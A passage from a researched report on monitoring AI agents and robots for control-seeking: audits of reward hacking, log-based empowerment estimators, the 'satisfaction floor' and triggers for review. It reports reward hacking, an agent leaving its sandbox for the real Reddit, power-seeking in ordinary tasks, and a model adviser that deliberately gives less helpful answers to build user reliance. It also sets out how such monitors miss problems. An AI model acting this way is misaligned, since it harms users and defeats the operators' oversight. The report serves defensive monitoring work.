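An auditor's choice of trajectories can matter more than the number checked. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compared targeted and random selection under the same budget for a reliable but resource-intensive checker, with a penalty for every hack found. On one set of programming problems, checking groups of solutions in a targeted order eliminated hacking within about ten training steps. Checking groups in random order left hacks in 36% to 52% of attempts late in training, compared with 53% without any audit. The targeted audits also used about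 half as many checks, because the budget shrank as hacking became rarer.

Automated auditors are better at noticing that something went wrong than at finding where. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 596 runs of language-model agents, averaging 24 steps. A language model wrote 536 of these runs, and the other 60 are reconstructions based on audits of real office agents. The runs involve no attacks. In the unsafe ones, the agent itself makes a mistake, such as sending money without confirming the recipient. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how many problems the auditor finds with how many of its alarms are correct. The scores below come from the model-written runs, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the auditors would do on real logs.

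| What the auditor had to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a complete run was unsafe | 80 | 91 |
| Find the risky steps and name the exact type of mistake | 38 | 73 |
| Decide whether an unfinished run was already unsafe | 64 | Not tested |

Stronger models are now available than those tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so the gap between models and human auditors may have narrowed. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating a high score as proof that an agent is safe to deploy. One of their five categories of mistake is acting beyond what the user authorised. A control-seeking robot has no user request to check its actions against, so auditors have to check them against the list of forbidden outcomes instead.

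### Low empowerment as a safety filter

Some researchers propose using empowerment to protect robots that do have a task. A robot about to crash or get stuck can reach few future states, so a program could discourage or block any action that leads to a state with low empowerment. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes such a filter for a robot arm, but describes only the expected results of its experiments.

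The experiments that researchers have reported change the reward instead of blocking actions. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), adding empowerment to the reward for reaching a goal led a simulated agent to avoid a short, dangerous route in favour of a longer, safer one. *C-STEP* multiplies a navigation reward $r_d$ by a term for the robot's freedom of movement:

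$$r = r_d \,\log(c\,V)$$

$V$ is the volume of space that the robot can reach within a set time without colliding. A smaller $c$ makes the robot more cautious. A simulated drone trained on the navigation reward alone reached its target on 82 of 100 maps. With the extra term, it succeeded on 89 to 99, depending on $c$, and the most cautious version took about a second longer to get past the obstacle.

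These results show that empowerment can make a simulated robot more careful, but not that it works as a filter, because *C-STEP* doesn't forbid any actions. The paper also includes no significance tests, comparisons with other safety methods or trials on a physical drone. If the time limit is too long, every sampled path may end in a collision, and if it is too short, nothing seems dangerous. The paper suggests using the time the robot needs to stop from full speed.

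A designer should also check whether the formula could make a robot that can't get back to open space do better by crashing at once. When $V$ falls below $1/c$, the reward becomes negative, and a collision stops the negative rewards by ending the episode. The most cautious drone had the highest threshold but also the best success rate, so the problem evidently didn't dominate in those trials.

Even a perfect measure of the robot's control would leave out effects on everything else. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that maximising empowerment discourages irreversible damage but encourages the agent to interfere with its surroundings. Penalising only a loss of empowerment doesn't solve this, because an action can make one state unreachable and another reachable, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) also argues. A robot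 that seals one door and breaks open another may be able to reach as many rooms as before, in which case it would receive no penalty.

Other safety methods check for a specific way out instead of measuring how many futures remain. *SAFTER* (2026) takes the command proposed by a robot's policy, simulates a fixed backup manoeuvre, and makes the smallest correction that keeps the manoeuvre safe. In one configuration, this requires checking 2,400 distances, covering 120 directions at each of 20 moments. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) lets a robot use an uncertified controller as long as it can still hand over to a trusted recovery behaviour, and demonstrates this on a quadrotor. A drone in a narrow shaft with one reliable way out would pass such a check despite having little empowerment.

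In the hypothetical warehouse, a filter based on control over the crates would do the opposite of what the auditor wants. With a three-step horizon, the fire exit has the highest empowerment in the aisle, so the filter would let the robot stand there. A charging station out of reach of both crates would have zero bits of empowerment, so the filter would keep the robot away from it.

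## Monitoring an agent in use

An agent rewarded for control goes where it can control the most, so a change in its surroundings can change its behaviour even if its code stays the same. Removing a harmless object can be enough. Suppose the hypothetical warehouse robot's reward counts the levels of both crates and the setting of any display on the building's network. During testing, a display with 16 settings stood in bay 7. With a three-step horizon, the robot could set both the display and the nearby crate from bay 6 or bay 7, giving it 64 possible outcomes, or 6 bits. The fire exit in bay 4 offered only 2.81 bits, so a robot that planned ahead stayed at the far end of the aisle. If somebody unplugs the display, the exit again offers the most control, and the robot's clean test record no longer shows how it will behave.

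New permissions and new people can have the same effect. If the reward includes influence over where people stand, a new employee who always steps aside when the robot beeps gives the robot something new to control.

How quickly the behaviour changes depends on the agent. One that recalculates its control at every step, like the block-world agents, responds at once. A trained network with fixed weights may ignore a device unlike anything in its training and start using it only if training continues.

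### What logs can show

A log records what the agent observed, what it did and what happened afterwards. An operator can use it to estimate the agent's effective empowerment, but not the potential empowerment of an agent that stands still. Even estimating effective empowerment requires some variety in the agent's actions, which may come from different users' requests or from deliberate randomness.

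Logs can also help the operator find new things the agent controls. For each variable, the operator trains one model to predict its next value from the current state, and a second model that also receives the agent's action. If the second model predicts better, the action may be affecting the variable, but a shared cause can produce the same result. For example, if the lights come on at eight o'clock and the robot starts work at eight, its first movement predicts the lights, so both models also need the time of day as an input. Randomising a few harmless actions is a stronger check.

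### Scoring agents from their recordings

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020), an early attempt to score agents this way, recorded seven agents in three Atari games and five agents in Minecraft, for about 2.1 billion steps in total. Some had trained for points, some for curiosity and some for both. One acted at random and one did nothing. The study shrank each screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, counted how often each action led from one screen to another, and calculated one-step effective empowerment directly from these counts.

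Across all 26 pairs of agent and game, this measure correlated at 0.41 with the game's reward and at 0.66 with similarity to human play, meaning the share of screens that the agent and human players had in common. Two other measures, of how varied the screens were and how much an agent could have learned from them, correlated more strongly with both.

The agent that did nothing accounts for some of the correlation between empowerment and reward. In Breakout, the published values give a correlation of 0.48 for all seven agents, but −0.32 without that one. The random agent had the highest empowerment, because almost every action in Breakout moves the paddle. In Seaquest, the correlation without the idle agent is still positive, at 0.53. Six agents per game are too few to establish a trend, but the Breakout result is a reason not to treat high empowerment as a sign of competence.

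Counting screens doesn't work for agents that read and write text, because one situation can have many descriptions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed an estimator for this case, called EELMA. It works as follows:

1. Collect records of the agent at work. Each contains an observation, the action that followed and a later observation, a random number of steps ahead.
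2. Use a pretrained language model to turn each text into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of one situation get similar numbers.
3. As Myers and colleagues did for their assistant, train one score with the action and another without it, then average the difference between the two. The wrong candidates come from other runs.

The average difference between the two scores estimates how many bits the action adds to a prediction of the future. The calculation doesn't use the agent's goal or reward. The difference isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

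Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, where direct counting gives a reference value. Rank correlations between its estimates and the counts across states were 0.80 to 0.94. The evidence is less consistent when a language model rewords the observations. For the reworded Tower of Hanoi, the main results give a typical error of 0.13 bits, but an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits where direct counting gives 0.295. An operator relying on the 0.025-bit estimate would conclude that the agent had almost no influence.

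They then ran four language models on WebArena, a set of sandboxed websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with more estimated control also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site the two were unrelated, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. If control and reward were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about one time in seven. EELMA's estimates had a stronger positive correlation with reward than five simpler measures did, such as how many different states the agent visited. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3, are well behind current ones, so an operator would need to repeat the comparison.

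### False alarms and high-control moments

An agent's estimated control can be high even when it performs poorly. In a test of customer-service agents for a retailer, the smallest model had the highest estimated control because it invented many invalid commands. Each command produced a different error message, so the model's actions predicted what it would see next. An alarm based on this estimate would have gone off for an agent that was achieving almost nothing.

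The other case was Qwen2.5-32B, which performed poorly on the copy of Reddit but had about as much estimated control as two better models. In 43 of 106 runs it left the test environment, mostly for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as an error that inflated the estimate, but for a safety monitor it would be a successful detection, because the agent was acting where it wasn't supposed to. An operator can therefore look for runs with high estimated control and little task success, then read them to find out which of the two explanations applies.

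Song and colleagues also looked at which moments had high estimates. They removed the automatic log-in from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in in 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, probably because a correct username is useless without the password.

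Control can't be negative, so the −0.09 is an estimation error a third as large as the signal. The comparison is also between averages, so it doesn't establish how many individual log-ins an alarm would catch or how often it would go off for nothing. Still, the estimator produced this result without any information that passwords matter, which makes it a promising way to choose which parts of a long log a person should read.

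### Gaining control without a reward for it

The agent's task required it to log in, and the instructions printed in the paper include the address of a page of passwords. A high estimate when it logged in is therefore no evidence that the agent was seeking control for its own sake.

An agent trained on a control objective is rewarded for gaining access to a system, so when it logs in successfully, the operator wants to know whether it now controls something it was forbidden to control. If the agent was given a task instead, the operator wants to know whether the task required the access. A log of successful log-ins looks the same in both cases. The operator can learn more by assigning tasks that need no log-in and checking whether the agent logs in anyway.

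*SysAdmin* (2026) measured power-seeking by language models that had assigned tasks and access to a computer system. A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of 2,800 runs (1.8%). Human reviewers confirmed 40 of these (1.4% of all runs) and found no missed cases among the unflagged runs they examined. This is evidence that power-seeking sometimes occurs during ordinary tasks, but we can infer little from it about how often an agent trained on empowerment would do the same.

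A third case is a capable agent with neither a task nor a control reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each agent controlled a body that could move, jump, and carry, place or throw objects. It could keep written notes, but the island reset every hour.

Some of the agents' behavior is consistent with seeking control. One found that throwing a rock hard enough created new blocks, and noted that this changed what it could build. Eight reached the highest point on the island. But the agents also spent hours drawing with blocks, inventing sports and resting. One drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions and never climbed onto a raised platform, although it could have done so by jumping.

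The study doesn't establish that capable agents seek control when left alone. Its main instructions described the agents as curious and easily bored, and the researchers looked for signs of play rather than measuring empowerment. The island was also a poor place to look for stockpiling, because the hourly reset made it pointless. The drawings are ambiguous, since an agent rewarded for distinguishable skills might also produce a different figure each time. A better test would estimate how many states each agent could reach and check whether it preferred places and objects that increased that number.

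The agents' notes may matter more for monitoring than their motives. The model's weights never changed, but agents with 30 hours of notes later placed an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents without notes. When Cloos and colleagues deleted one agent's notes about making blocks, the typical number of towers it built fell from six to two. Six agents also discovered that an object thrown during a jump goes much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known. An operator should therefore log changes to an agent's memory as carefully as changes to its code, and shouldn't assume that the developer's list of controllable things is complete.

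### Whether people still get what they want

An operator who monitors only the agent can miss when the people around it lose control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure, the *satisfaction floor*, that an operator can calculate from logs of people's interactions with a system. It compares how often people reach their goal with how often they would reach it by chance.

The operator lists $N$ possible goals and divides the log into periods in which a person pursues one of them. Let $P$ be the share of periods in which the person reaches that goal, and $K$ the average number of listed goals that come true in a period, whether or not anyone wanted them. A goal picked at random then comes true with probability $q = K/N$. If all $N$ goals are equally likely, the floor is

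$$P\log_2\frac{P}{q} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-q}$$

Like the minimum $B$ described earlier, this is a lower limit on goal revelation, but it allows several goals to come true at once.

Suppose warehouse staff have ten possible goals and an average of 1.5 come true in each period, so a goal picked at random has a 15% chance of coming true. If staff reach their own goal 80% of the time, the floor is 1.51 bits. If a new robot gets in the way and their success rate falls to 50%, the floor drops to 0.49 bits. At a 15% success rate, the floor is zero because pursuing a goal no longer makes it more likely to come true.

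If the success rate keeps falling, however, the floor rises again, to 0.23 bits when staff never reach their goals, because the formula measures distance from chance in either direction. For the two-lamp panel described earlier, the floor is 0.65 bits with the correct wiring and 0.86 bits with the wires swapped, so that people never get the lamp they want. An operator who watched only the floor would think the panel had improved, so the success rate and the chance rate need to be reported with it.

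The floor can also fall when people have everything they want. If a robot completes all ten jobs before anybody asks, $P$ and $q$ are both 100% and the floor is zero, because the staff's choices no longer affect what happens.

The opposite error occurs if people stop trying to do what the robot prevents. Their remaining goals are the easy ones, so the recorded success rate stays high. Goals are then no longer equally likely, as the calculation assumes, so an operator should check how often people pursue each one. The labels must also be correct, and small samples are noisy. With 100 periods and a success rate of 80%, sampling error alone could put the floor anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against using the floor as a reward, since that would give the system an incentive to corrupt the measurement.

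*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) compares several measures of power and rejects empowerment as an index of lost human control, because it doesn't depend on what the person values. If a robot takes over the lock on someone's front door and gives them a lamp with 16 colours, they lose 1 bit of empowerment and gain 4, a net rise of 3 bits, even though they can no longer lock the door.

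The objection applies more to high values than to low ones. A very low value is still a warning, because someone whose empowerment over everything that matters to them is close to zero can't reliably choose among several goals. Oberman's own index compares what a person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can achieve now. It measures the right kind of loss, but the operator has to know what the person originally wanted.

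Oberman's model also shows why one check at deployment isn't enough. An adviser can only send messages, and a person relies on it by following some fraction of its advice. The adviser earns approval, which rises with this reliance. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that increases reliance. In one worked example, reliance starts at zero, so a check on the first day would find none. Each less helpful answer then closes 1% of the remaining gap to complete reliance. Without resets, and if reliance doesn't fade, the best policy builds it for 64 rounds, until the person follows 47% of the advice. If a reset returns reliance to zero every 15 rounds, the adviser has no reason to build it, but it does have a reason if the resets come every 16 rounds.

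This is a simple mathematical model, not a study of real users. The adviser has no control objective, but it gains influence because influence increases approval. The lesson for monitoring is that an operator has to keep measuring anything the agent's behaviour can change.

### Triggers for a review

When a trigger fires, the operator should return the agent to the permissions it had during testing, or stop it if that isn't possible. An auditor then recalculates the small model and repeats the pre-release tests that the change affects.

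| Trigger | What starts a review | How it can give a false alarm | How it can miss a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new controllable variable | Somebody adds, moves or removes a device, changes a permission or brings in another agent. Or the agent's actions begin to predict something they didn't predict before. | The device is out of reach, or a shared cause such as the time of day explains the prediction. | Nobody knows that the agent can control the variable, or the agent hasn't tried yet. |
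| A rising estimate without a known cause | Estimated control exceeds its level at approval by more than the estimator's normal variation, with no change in tasks or equipment to explain it. | The agent produces varied error messages, or the operator has retrained the estimator. | The agent holds a powerful position without acting, or always acts in the same way. |
| A falling floor for users | The floor or the success rate falls by more than sampling error can explain. | People attempt harder goals, or the agent meets their needs before they ask. | People give up on blocked goals, or reach their goals less often than chance would give, which can raise the floor. |

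Estimates can vary a lot between training runs of the estimator. When Song and colleagues trained EELMA three times on the same records of o3 using the shopping site, the estimates were 0.48, 0.58 and 0.60 bits. A rise of 0.1 bits after retraining the estimator could therefore occur without any change in the agent. The operator should use one trained estimator for routine comparisons and, before replacing it, run both the old and new versions on the same logs.

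The operator should always compare the estimate with its level at approval. An estimate that rises by 0.01 bits a week would never set off an alarm that compares each week with the last, but after a year it would be about half a bit higher. Because all three triggers can miss a problem, the operator should also set a date for the next full review and hold it even if none of them fires.
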